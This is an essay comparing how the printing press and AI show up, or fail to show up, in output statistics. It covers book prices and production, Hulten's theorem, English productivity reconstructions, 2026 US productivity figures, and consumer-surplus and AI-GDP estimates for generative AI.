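# How cognitive technologies change society when output statistics miss them: printing, AI and the choice of measure

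## What printing did, and how its effects can be measured

To print with movable type, a printer arranges individual metal letters into a page, inks them, presses sheets of paper against them to make many identical copies, and then reuses the letters for the next page. Europeans adopted the method around 1450. Historians rank it among the great inventions, but economists find almost no trace of its effects in Europe's income or productivity per head.

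*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) cites conflicting judgments of how much printing mattered. Fernand Braudel ranked it with artillery and ocean navigation as one of the three great technological revolutions between 1400 and 1800, and John Roberts described its outcome as "dwarfing in scale anything which had occurred since the invention of writing". But the economic historian Gregory Clark judged its effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small". These judgments rest on different kinds of evidence, so part of the dispute is about what to measure.

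That question also matters for AI. Like writing before it, printing is a cognitive technology, meaning one that changes how people record, copy, find, combine or produce ideas, and AI is a newer example. If the usual economic statistics can stay flat through a change as large as the one historians describe, they may also stay flat through a large change caused by AI. But if historians have overrated printing, the flat statistics were accurate.

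### The press, the price of books and the number of books

Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith, set up the first European press at Mainz, in Germany, between 1446 and 1450. Printers in East Asia had worked from carved blocks for centuries, and some Europeans had begun to do the same. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* credits Gutenberg above all with the hand mould, a tool for casting metal letters quickly. The alloy and the casting process were trade secrets, and the first known printed instructions date from 1540, so the technique spread through people who had learned it. Most of the master printers who set up shop across Europe before 1500 were Germans trained by Gutenberg's partners or by their former apprentices, as Dittmar explains on the economics site VoxEU.

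Printers reached a few German cities in the 1460s, Rome in 1467, Venice in 1469, and Florence, Milan and Bologna in 1471. By 1500 they had worked in 205 of the 1,811 European cities in Dittmar's main count, or 11 per cent. The share was 18 per cent in the Netherlands, 16 in Germany and 14 in Italy. In England, printers had worked in three of 165 cities. The count includes every town that reached 5,000 inhabitants at any time between 1000 and 1800, so many of the places without a press were very small in 1500. But 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had no press either.

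Books were hard to transport because they were heavy and damp ruined them. Transporting and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. A printer who wanted to sell a work from a distant city often found it cheaper to reprint it than to import copies.

Printing saved a great deal of labour. Clark estimates that a scribe could copy about 3,000 words a day, so copying a Bible would take 136 days. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins to print 1,025 copies of a text. A scribe would have charged one florin for each copy, a price per copy 341 times as high. Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics, reports both calculations.

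The price of books fell by less than 341-fold, since paper, type and unsold stock also cost money. Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, a preliminary paper, gathered records of more than 1,600 sales between 1460 and 1625. About half come from the notes of Hernando Colón, Christopher Columbus's son, who bought books in 41 cities and recorded what each had cost. Dittmar estimated the trend from 1,474 of the sales, the latest of them in 1618. Measured in days of a labourer's wages, the price per page fell by 2.4 per cent a year. Part of that fall came from changes in the books themselves. When Dittmar adjusted for page size, illustrations, coloured ink, parchment, binding and 37 categories of subject, the fall was 1.7 or 1.8 per cent a year.

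Dittmar writes that books frequently cost a year's wages in 1460 and less than a day's by the mid-1500s. Elsewhere in the same paper, 200 pages cost nearly 100 days' wages in the 1460s and fall below one day's only by 1600. The yearly rates of decline imply a smaller fall still. Over 140 years, a decline of 2.4 per cent a year cuts a price to about a thirtieth, and 1.7 per cent to about an eleventh. Books clearly became cheaper, but the largest estimates of the fall warrant some caution.

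Older price series show a smaller total fall. Clark's English prices dropped 75 per cent between 1450 and 1530, then settled at about a third of their level before Gutenberg. Jan Luiten van Zanden's Dutch series fell by two thirds in the first fifty years and by another half over the next three centuries. Dittmar objects that Clark used valuations of dead people's estates without allowing for the kind of book, and that van Zanden inferred prices from the cost of inputs. The three series are fairly close for the first half-century, when Dittmar's yearly rates imply a fall of around 60 to 70 per cent, but they diverge afterwards. The evidence for the years before 1450 is thin, as Clark found only 32 English price quotations.

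The number of books is the other half of the basic record. The standard estimates come from *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009), which covers Western Europe over thirteen centuries. The figures below are from that paper, as reproduced in Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, and include printed books only if they have at least 50 pages.

| Century | Handwritten books | Printed books |
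|---|---|---|
| 14th | 2.7 million | none |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | very few | 217 million |
| 17th | very few | 532 million |
| 18th | very few | 984 million |

Buringh and Van Zanden estimated the output of printed books by multiplying the number of titles in library catalogues by an assumed number of copies per edition, which rose from 100 in the 1450s to about 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. They call their totals low because they made no allowance for lost editions. Jonathan Green, Frank McIntyre and Paul Needham tried to allow for these, and Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) reports that their work suggests more than 20 million books were printed in the fifteenth century.

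Book production was already growing before Gutenberg. It rose by around 1 per cent a year over the whole thirteen centuries, and medieval growth accompanied the spread of monasteries, universities and towns. AI Impacts calculates that output doubled every 104 years before 1450 and every 43 years afterwards, though it warns that the manuscript figures depend on many correction factors.

Buringh and Van Zanden derived their literacy rates from their estimates of how many books people consumed. According to *Charting The "Rise Of The West"*, the data platform Baselight's entry for the estimates, they used book prices and an assumed sensitivity of demand to price to infer how many people could read. Anyone who cites both the book counts and those literacy rates is using the same evidence twice.

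### Output measures, and how historians rebuild them

The economists' doubts are based on output measures, the statistics of what an economy produces. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a period. "Final" means that paper sold to a printer counts only once, as part of the price of the book. GDP per head, the usual measure of average income, is GDP divided by population.

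Total factor productivity is the growth in output that extra labour, capital and other inputs do not explain. For an economy that lives mainly by farming, land is the most important of those other inputs, and the calculation is

growth of productivity = growth of output − (*a* × growth of labour + *b* × growth of capital + *c* × growth of land),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of national income that go to each and add up to one. Suppose that output grows by 10 per cent, labour by 8 per cent with a share of one half, capital by 5 per cent with a share of one fifth, and land not at all. The inputs account for 5 points of the 10, and productivity has grown by the other 5. Better techniques raise this remainder. So does anything else that economists have failed to count among the inputs.

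Nobody kept output statistics in 1500, so historians reconstruct them. Where archives are rich, as in Britain and Holland, they add up farming, industry and services from surviving records of harvests, trade and prices. Where archives are poorer, as in Italy and Spain, they use wages and food prices to estimate how much food people bought, treat that as a guide to farm output, and estimate the rest of the economy from the share of people living in towns. According to Our World in Data's notes on the Maddison Project, the largest collection of such estimates, much of the work on pre-industrial economies uses this indirect method. A few tax surveys, such as Tuscany's of 1427 and Holland's of 1514, allow a fuller calculation, and historians use them as benchmarks for other estimates. The estimates cover few places. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine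 learning* counts five European countries or regions with Maddison figures for the 1300s and 11 for 1750.

Historians with good series for incomes and prices can also estimate productivity without measuring output directly. Everything an economy produces ends up as somebody's income, whether wages, rent or a return on capital. If the same workers, land and capital produce more, those payments must on average buy more.

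However, wages alone can be a very misleading measure of productivity. The plague of the fourteenth century killed so many people that the survivors had more land each and earned more, without any improvement in technique. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, allow for these swings in population when they use wages to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. They find no growth before 1600, then about 2 per cent a decade until 1800. Clark (2024), in *The Industrial Revolution*, puts the growth of efficiency in England close to zero before 1800. On either estimate, printing had been in Europe for at least 150 years before English productivity began to rise at a measurable pace. England has some of the best records in Europe, but it is an awkward place to look for the effects of printing because only three of its cities had presses by 1500.

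When these reconstructions are used to study printing, estimates made by the indirect method cannot independently confirm that growing towns were richer, because they already use urbanisation as an input. Historians can also easily leave books out of the prices they use to convert money incomes into real incomes. Dittmar notes that Philip Hoffman and colleagues left books out when they studied what the affluent paid for a range of goods after 1500.

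### What else one could measure

The price and quantity of what a technology makes, here books, show how fast the technology spread and how cheap its products became. Consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it, is meant to measure the benefit that a market price leaves out. Population growth in the places that adopt a technology can stand in for income, since people in early modern Europe moved to towns that offered a living. Measures of institutional change track which churches, schools, laws and governments a place keeps or replaces. Changes in who does what kind of intellectual work appear in university teaching, graduates' careers and scholars' pay. Historians infer changes in belief from religious allegiance and from what people wrote and read.

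### Four tests for a measure

These measures can disagree, and choosing one because it makes printing look most or least important would not resolve the disagreement. Four tests help to judge the measures.

A useful measure of a technology's effects should change more where the technology arrived than where it did not. Printing is well suited to this comparison because presses reached some cities and not others, and books were expensive to carry between them. National GDP can't show differences between cities. City wages are hardly better. Dittmar found real wage series for 20 cities, but only eight went back to the early 1400s, and all eight of those cities had a press by 1500, so there are none without a press to compare them with. City populations do allow a comparison, but simply comparing cities with and without presses would mislead, because printers preferred big towns. Among cities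 with known populations, the 30 per cent that had a press by 1500 held 58 per cent of the urban population. The comparison has to be between cities that were similar before the printers came.

A measure should also be a leading indicator, meaning that it moves before output does. English productivity was flat until 1600, long after printing arrived, and book prices moved well before then. But moving first is weak evidence of causation, and some measures were already rising before printing. Production of handwritten books nearly doubled between the fourteenth century and the fifteenth. For a measure like that, the relevant evidence is a break in its growth rate.

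A measure of printing's effects should be something people at the time could have observed. Some effects were plain to them. In 1474 the chronicler Werner Rolewinck praised printing as "the art of arts, the science of sciences", and wrote that works once open to a few students in Paris or Athens were now spreading among all nations. Colón recorded that a book cost 8 negmit in Antwerp on 29 July 1531, when a gold ducat was worth 320. But no one alive in 1531 could have known the GDP per head of Brabant, or how many books Europe had printed since Gutenberg, because modern scholars worked those figures out centuries later. The figures are still good evidence about printing, but their equivalents would come too late for someone who has to make decisions while a technology is spreading.

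A measure should not also move for technologies that changed little, and this is the hardest test to apply. Cheaper books alone do poorly on it. English book prices seem to have dropped around 1350 as well, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment, and few people would rank that change with Gutenberg's. Many other things that the affluent bought also became cheaper after 1500, relative to what labourers bought. Historians rarely collect data on inventions that came to nothing, so there are few cases for checking how often a promising measure gives a false alarm. English productivity gave none in the three and a half centuries before 1600, but it did not move for anything else in that period either, so its lack of movement after printing is hard to interpret.

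## The view that output is the right test

Because recorded incomes stayed flat after 1450, some economists conclude that printing mattered mostly to the small minority who bought books. They reason that a technology important enough to change a society should change how much that society produces.

Output is a good test partly because it measures everything in one unit. Nobody can directly compare a million printed pages with a better plough, but market prices give both a value in money. A historian can therefore ask how much the press, the plough or the steam engine each added to output, in any century with usable records.

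GDP is also hard to bias in an invention's favour. A count of books will always favour printing, because an invention that makes books cheap is bound to increase their number. Printing raised GDP only by what it added on balance. Printers, typefounders and papermakers would otherwise have done other work, and the loss of that work offsets part of the value of what they printed.

Finally, output is closely related to how people lived. In a draft of *A Farewell to Alms*, a book on world economic history, Clark (2006) counts the food, clothing, heat, light, housing and furnishings available per person and finds no upward trend anywhere before 1800. Other measures of welfare show no improvement either. Life expectancy at birth was 30 to 35 years in 1800, the same as for the first foragers, and people had been taller in the Neolithic. On this evidence, three and a half centuries after Gutenberg,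 most Europeans were no better fed and lived no longer than their distant ancestors.

### Why a small industry has a small effect

Clark applied this reasoning to printing in 2001. According to Dittmar, Clark called the effect "unmeasurably small" because printing was a tiny part of the economy and demand for books responded only modestly to price. The first reason depends on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978.

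Suppose that a better press lets printers make the same books with 10 per cent less labour, paper and equipment. Before the improvement, the resources that went into books cost some share *s* of GDP. The economy can now move a tenth of them into other work. In competitive markets employers pay workers and owners of capital roughly what they add to output, so the freed resources will produce goods worth about what they used to cost, which is 0.1 × *s* of GDP. Repeating this for every industry gives Hulten's theorem:

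growth of the economy's productivity = *s*₁ × *g*₁ + *s*₂ × *g*₂ + …,

where *s* is an industry's sales divided by GDP and *g* is the growth of its own productivity. The shares can add up to more than one, because flour counts once as the miller's sales and again inside the baker's. For a product that goes mostly to final buyers, as books did, *s* is close to the share of all spending that goes on it.

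The falling price of books gives a rough value for *g*. If printers compete and their main cost is labour, a fall in the price of a book measured in days' wages is a rise in what a day of labour can produce. Allowing for changes in the kinds of book on sale, Dittmar's price records fell by 1.7 per cent a year, which an article on the LSE website compares to modern rates of productivity growth. If books took an assumed 0.1 per cent of spending, then

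0.001 × 1.7 per cent = 0.0017 percentage points a year,

or about 0.17 per cent in a century. A labourer who worked 250 days a year would have gained, after a hundred years of ever cheaper books, less than half a day's pay.

The assumed share matters, and a rough count suggests it is reasonable. Buringh and Van Zanden's estimate of 217 million books for the sixteenth century is about 2.2 million a year. If Western Europe had around 65 million people, that is one book a year for every 30 of them. If half of those 30 people worked 250 days a year, they worked 3,750 days in total. Dittmar's price evidence is consistent with a typical book costing between one and 11 days' wages in mid-century, or 0.03 to 0.3 per cent of that labour. Books' share of total income was lower, since income also included rent and profit.

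| Assumed share of spending | Yearly fall in price | Gain per year | Gain in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.0017 points | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.0024 points | 0.24% |
| 0.3% | 2.4% | 0.0072 points | 0.72% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.017 points | 1.7% |

Even the last row, which assumes a share far above anything the count supports, gives a gain too small for historians to find in medieval and early modern records of harvests and wages. So the calculation explains why the statistics are flat even though printing was a remarkable improvement in how books were made.

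### What the reconstructed series show for 1450 to 1700

England offers the best evidence, and Bouscasse and colleagues make the case for stagnation in an unusually simple way. They compare real wages with population, since more workers on the same land earn less. The logarithm of the wage is then

*w* = constant + *a* − *α* × *l*,

where *a* is the logarithm of productivity, *l* that of the number of workers, and *α* measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. The Black Death gives a value for *α*, because the plague killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, they find that *α* is 0.70, so 1 per cent more workers lowers wages by 0.7 per cent. With *α* known, anything else that moves wages is a change in productivity.

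In 1630 England had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more.

After that, wages and population began to rise together. The most likely date for the start of growth is 1600, but the estimate is uncertain. Bouscasse and colleagues put the probability that growth began before 1640 at 59 per cent, and before 1680 at 73 per cent. They looked for a start date only between 1550 and 1800, so they could not have found one in the first decades of printing. But their productivity estimates do cover those decades, and the estimated level was about the same in 1600 as in the late thirteenth century.

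Other historians estimate past English output by different methods and get different results. Stephen Broadberry and co-authors, who add up production by sector, find slow but steady growth in GDP per person from 1270. Clark, who works from payments to labour, land and capital, finds productivity no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find it 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Part of the gap between Clark's estimate and theirs comes from an error in Clark's 2010 series, which Clark later corrected. The error produced a false fall of about 22 per cent between the 1540s and the 1550s, more than a hundred times the gain calculated above for a century of cheaper books.

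The dispute between Clark and Broadberry's group is largely about how many days people worked. Clark multiplies daily wages by a constant number of days. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2017) replied that the resulting estimates of farm output "flout historical and geographical reality". In a separate series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, days of work fall sharply after the Black Death, recover by the early seventeenth century and then rise well past their old level. When Bouscasse and colleagues used this series, they still found that growth began around 1600, but at 3 per cent a decade instead of 2. The dispute matters for the output view because income per head can rise simply when people work more days, which does not obviously improve how they live.

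One defence of printing against these series is that a poor society turns better technology into more people instead of higher incomes. Clark's book relies on this mechanism, the Malthusian trap, which Thomas Malthus described in 1798. If the trap worked quickly, flat incomes would reveal little about technology, so Clark infers the pace of invention from population growth and puts it at "well below 0.1% per year" before 1800. But newer work by Bouscasse and colleagues finds that the trap worked very slowly in England. After a plague, population needed between 115 and 356 years to recover half its losses, depending on how one counts days of work. A real gain in income from printing would therefore have lasted for generations, long enough to appear in the wage series, which supports the output view on this point.

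The series are less useful for explaining why growth began when it did. Bouscasse and colleagues list printing and the spread of literacy among the plausible causes, along with the Reformation, the rise of independent farmers and the expansion of overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, and the East India Company was founded in 1600. A single national series with one turning point cannot separate these causes, so the figures fit both the view that printing had no effect and the view that its effect came after a delay of 150 years.

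### The same arithmetic for AI

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied Hulten's theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for tasks that made up about 4.6 per cent of GDP, and that AI would lower the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 per cent on average. Multiplying the two figures gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 per cent over the decade, which he presented as an upper limit.

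That estimate is now out of date, because its inputs came from early studies of chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites research which finds that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year, and other work in which new models complete longer and longer software tasks. Both the range of tasks and the saving on each keep changing. The method may still be right, so the next step is to look at recent productivity.

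American labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The rise within the quarter was about 0.9 per cent, which would amount to 3.6 per cent if it continued for a year. In manufacturing the annual rate was only 0.3 per cent. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, productivity in the whole non-farm business sector rose by 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

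How much of this is due to AI is disputed. Labour productivity rises when technology improves, but also when firms buy more equipment for each worker or use their equipment more heavily. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) reports Federal Reserve research attributing much of the recent gain to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

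*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes two economists who disagree. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, speaking before the third-quarter figures came out, calculated that none of the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from total factor productivity, and that it was falling in 2026. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, put average labour productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1 per cent a year. He thought AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period.

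Half a point is already about three quarters of what Acemoglu allowed for a full decade, although the figures are not strictly comparable because labour productivity includes the effect of extra equipment. Spread over more than six years, it is less than a tenth of a point a year, in a series that rose by almost a whole point in a single quarter. By November, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reported signs of an AI gain but called them "debatable and not large". The latest yearly figure, 2.1 per cent, equals the average since 2019, so it does not support the case for an acceleration.

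Furman's November article also weakens the claim that output is hard to inflate. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the US economy would look without data centre construction. The construction had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying boom in share prices. The increase was that small because the US imports most of the equipment. It came from extra spending, which would raise GDP for a time even if the finished data centres turned out to be useless. Output can therefore rise during a boom because of enthusiasm for a technology, before it has made anyone more productive.

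### Where the theorem can go wrong

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, because it treats each industry's share of spending as fixed and a large fall in price can change that share. Clark's argument that demand for books was unresponsive implies that their share shrank as they became cheaper. The European totals suggest the opposite. Output rose from an average of about 50,000 handwritten books a year in the fifteenth century to 2.2 million mostly printed ones in the sixteenth, more than forty times as many. Between 1460 and 1550 the price fell to between a fifth and a ninth of its earlier level, based on Dittmar's yearly rates. Spending on books, measured in days of labour, therefore rose to perhaps five to nine times its earlier level, though some of the increase came from new readers and new things to read rather than lower prices. Still, allowing for a changing share adds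 little to the estimated gain from printing, because the share began so low. Even if the cost of books had fallen 341-fold, as in the Florentine example, a constant share of 0.1 per cent would give a gain of only 0.6 per cent.

For AI the same correction could be large. Suppose that AI also took 0.1 per cent of spending and that customers received the full threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which is a generous assumption. The contribution would be about 0.11 percentage points a year, some 65 times the figure for books. If the share then doubled every year, the contribution would be nearly 0.9 points by the fourth year. But the share could also fall. Where a job needs both work that AI does cheaply and work that only people can do, spending shifts towards the people, and the slower human work limits the gain. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over how the share will change,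 so a calculation that holds it fixed assumes an answer to the disputed question.

The theorem also measures value by market prices. A price reflects what the last buyer would pay, so it leaves out consumer surplus. The measure also averages over people who buy very different things. Clark's *Lifestyles of the Rich and Famous* (2004) compared the prices of goods that the English rich consumed with labourers' wages. Relative to wages, these prices fell almost as fast between 1300 and 1730 as between 1730 and 1869, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution. The poorest workers gained very little from 1280 to 1800. A scholar who spent 5 per cent of an income on books would have gained about 9 per cent in a century from falling prices, compared with 0.17 per cent for the average person. So output tracks how labourers lived, as the output view claims, but it misses a substantial change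 in the lives of people who bought books. This change is harder to dismiss as special pleading for printing because Clark documented it.

AI also makes output harder to measure. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. If statisticians record an improvement in software as a price increase, they will overstate inflation and understate output growth.

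The premise that matters most for printing is that there are no spillovers, meaning effects on people who neither bought nor sold the technology. The theorem does account for much of what books did for business. A merchant who buys a manual to save time on currency conversions pays for some of that saving in the price. But the theorem leaves out what happens when the merchant teaches the method to an apprentice or a rival copies it. Dittmar mainly objects that Clark, in arguing from the sector's tiny size, does not try to measure such effects.

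English productivity grew by about 0.2 per cent a year after 1600. For printing to account for a tenth of that growth, its total effect, including spillovers, would have to be about 12 times its direct effect. To account for all of it, the total would have to be nearly 120 times the direct effect. Multiples this large are possible for ideas, because a good method can spread to any number of users at almost no cost, but nothing in the national series supports them.

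The series do not rule them out either. In the simpler version of their estimate, Bouscasse and colleagues find that growth before 1600 averaged zero, with a range from −1 to 2 per cent a decade. The top of that range is more than a hundred times the direct gain from cheaper books, and England had no presses for most of the period. Clark's account of the Industrial Revolution also leaves room for a large effect on knowledge. In *A Farewell to Alms* he describes it as a "blip" on a much longer rise in knowledge that began in the Middle Ages or earlier, and argues that how much of that knowledge turned into efficiency depended on accidents of demand, trade and resources. If so, output is a poor guide to how fast knowledge was growing, even for an economist who believes that printing did almost nothing for output.

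## The view that output counts too little or too late

Many economists accept that an important technology should create economic value, but doubt that this value would show up in GDP and productivity statistics. Some argue that the statistics leave out some of it, especially the value of new goods, better quality and free services. If so, better measurement would already show large gains. Others argue that gains take years or decades to arrive, because firms have to reorganise before a new technology helps them much. In that case even perfect statistics might show little at first.

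### Value that price indexes miss

Statisticians turn spending into output by dividing it by a price index. If spending on lamps doubles and the price of lamps doubles too, output has not grown. The index goes wrong when the product changes. Suppose a new lamp costs twice as much as an old one and gives ten times as much light. An index of lamp prices will show that the price has doubled, although the price of light has fallen by four fifths.

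The economist William Nordhaus made lighting the classic case of this error in a chapter of *The Economics of New Goods*, a 1990s collection of papers. According to Hersh and Voth's *Sweet Diversity*, the history of lighting suggested that cost-of-living indexes had vastly underestimated how far the prices of many goods fell over 200 years. Charles Hulten, whose theorem underlies the output view, questioned the result in a comment on the chapter.

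Such corrections call for caution, partly because they compound. If price indexes had overstated inflation by one percentage point a year since 1800, people in 1800 would have been about seven times poorer than the usual figures imply. They spent most of their income on food and could not have survived on a seventh as much, so the error for food must have been much smaller than the error for light.

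Price indexes also handle new goods poorly. Hersh and Voth studied sugar, tea and coffee in England, where most wage series show no lasting improvement before 1800. One of the best-known series gives food a weight of 70 per cent and mainly tracks the price of grain. Meanwhile, sugar fell from over 32 pence a pound in 1600 to 8.3 pence in 1800, and tea fell from over 830 pence in 1690 to 72. By 1800 the English consumed about 23 pounds of sugar per head a year, and working-class households spent nearly a tenth of their budgets on the three goods.

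To value a new good, economists estimate the price at which people would stop buying it altogether. Consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve between that price and the price people pay. If the demand curve is a straight line, the area is a triangle, and

gain as a share of income ≈ *s* / (2 × *e*),

where *s* is the good's share of spending and *e* is the percentage fall in purchases when its price rises by 1 per cent. A good that takes a tenth of people's budgets, and that they are reluctant to give up (*e* = 0.5), is worth about 10 per cent of their income on top of what they pay for it.

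Hersh and Voth estimated *e* partly from wars at sea, which changed the price of imports for reasons unrelated to English tastes. By this estimate, the three goods were worth 10 to 14 per cent of income. A second method, which fits the whole path of prices and purchases over two centuries, gave 7 to 9 per cent. It came from *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers* (Greenwood and Kopecky, 2007), which found that personal computers were worth 2 to 3 per cent of consumer spending. So English living standards probably rose before 1800, even where the wage series are flat.

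The same formula gives a much smaller gain for printing. If books took 0.1 per cent of spending, as the earlier count suggested, and *e* was 0.5, the gain was 0.1 per cent of income. Demand for books was probably more responsive, which would make the gain smaller still. A straight-line demand curve can understate the value of the first few copies to people who badly want them, but it would have to understate the gain a hundredfold to bring books level with sugar and tea. Yet few historians would rank tea above the press. Consumer surplus measures how much buyers would miss a good, and they can miss a good very much even if it hasn't changed what they know or believe.

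### What people would accept to give up AI

Neither method works well for a free service, because no one can trace how demand responds to a price that is always zero. One solution is GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), a set of methods for adding consumer surplus to the national accounts. It relies on large online experiments in which people choose between keeping a good and taking money.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied it to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a stated sum. They offered each person one sum, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate what share would refuse any given offer.

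The average user would have needed $124.50 a month, and there were about 115 million users aged 18 to 64, so

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year.

The same calculation for July 2025 gives $116 billion, from an average valuation of $98 and about 99 million users. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. Average valuations fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users.

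Half of the users in March would have given up the tools for $11.40 a month or less. Multiplying that median by the number of users gives about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the published total of $172 billion. The published total is the right measure of how much American users gain altogether, because a total is the average times the number of people. The $16 billion is what they would gain if everyone valued AI as the median user does. The median itself is a better guide to how much AI matters to most users. It has risen quickly, from $0.52 in a smaller survey in December 2024 to $2.27 or $3.40 in July 2025 (the paper gives both figures).

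The average also depends heavily on the people who value AI most. Twelve per cent of respondents refused even $500, and the economists counted nobody's valuation as higher than that. They call this cap conservative, because a higher one would raise the total. In fact their method has no natural stopping point. The curve they fitted has the form

share refusing an offer of *p* dollars = 1 / (1 + (*p* / *m*)^*b*),

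where *m* is the median and *b* measures how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The reported median and average together imply that *b* is about 0.4. For any *b* of 1 or less, the area under the curve grows without limit, so without a cap the average would be infinite. Changing the cap, with the same curve, gives these approximate totals:

| Highest valuation counted | Average per user per month | Total per year |
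|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $90 billion |
| $500, as in the paper | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $200 | $280 billion |

Changes between surveys are more reliable than the level, because the cap and the wording stayed the same. The total surplus rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026. American GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so adding that increase to output would have raised the year's growth by about 0.2 percentage points, which is noticeable for one group of products but not transformative.

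There are other reasons to doubt the total. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often overstate values when no money changes hands. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so asking about giving it up raises the figure. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work. If some of them included the benefit of finishing work faster in their answers, part of the total may already be in GDP, and adding the total to GDP would count that part twice.

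*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* raises the deeper objection that what people want may have adapted to the product or been manipulated. Someone who has lost the habit of writing without a chatbot would ask for more money to give up the chatbot, and the survey would count that dependence as a gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out digital addiction, any loss of expertise, and effects on scientific discovery.

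Economists can avoid some of these problems by observing what people do. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses households' internet browsing to model their gains from ChatGPT. In the model, ChatGPT makes one of a household's activities slightly more productive, and the gain is roughly that improvement multiplied by the activity's previous value. Economists use the same method for whole economies, multiplying an activity's share by its improvement, so both calculations depend on a good estimate of the improvement.

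The AI survey allows a generous recheck of the figure for books. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from AI tools at about $14.2 billion in 2025, so American users gained at least $12 for every dollar that consumers spent. If sixteenth-century readers had also gained 12 times what they spent on books, then books, at 0.1 per cent of spending, would have been worth 1.2 per cent of income. Even then, the unrecorded value would have been about a tenth of what Hersh and Voth found for sugar, tea and coffee.

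### How much AI the economy produces

Consumer surplus measures what users gain, whereas Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) measures production. Its "AI GDP" treats American AI as an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells AI services back. The island's GDP is the value of what it makes minus the value of what it buys in.

Few companies publish the necessary figures, so the two economists estimated them. They took estimates of how much electricity AI data centres use, worked out how many hours of chip time that power supports, and multiplied by the rental price of each chip. This put spending on computing at $219 billion in 2025. They assumed that half went on training new models, which they count as investment, and half on running models for users. They multiplied the spending on running models by 1.5 to estimate the revenue from AI services.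 After subtracting electricity and labour, they put AI GDP in 2025 at about $251 billion, up 145 per cent in a year.

Next they adjusted for quality by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reached each level of performance on standard tests. Prices fell by about 97 per cent a year. Answers were also getting about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of the same service fell by about 94 per cent, and a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. Spending on running models had grown 2.4-fold, so output was about 39 times as large as the year before (2.4 × 16). Training improved more slowly, with the same amount of physical computing yielding three times as much effective computing. With running and training combined, AI output grew by 2,290 per cent in 2024 and 2,271 per cent in 2025. AI GDP, which also allows for inputs that grew more slowly, rose by 2,658 per cent in 2025.

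These adjustments are far larger than any made by statistical agencies, for which a fall of 20 to 30 per cent a year in a quality-adjusted price is extreme. But agencies can be too cautious. Korinek and McKelvey cite work by Jerry Hausman which found that leaving out mobile phones made the official American price index for telecommunications rise about 2.3 points a year too fast.

Multiplying AI's share of the economy in 2024 by the growth in AI output shows how much depends on the adjustment. AI GDP was $102 billion that year, or about 0.35 per cent of American GDP.

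| Assumed growth of AI output in 2025 | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 145% (spending only, no adjustment for quality) | 0.5 points |
| 266% (a tenth of the adjusted figure) | 0.9 points |
| 1,329% (half of the adjusted figure) | 4.7 points |
| 2,658% (the full adjusted figure) | 9.3 points |

The full figure would imply that the United States had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world in 2025, which seems implausible. It is so high partly because the last row values the AI of 2025 at 2024 prices, when the same service cost far more. At 2025 prices the increase is worth only about $240 billion, or 0.8 per cent of GDP. The standard American method averages the two approaches, which gives about 5 points. Korinek and McKelvey's own upper limits, 2 points for 2024 and 4 points for 2025, apply only if every improvement in AI passes straight into final goods.

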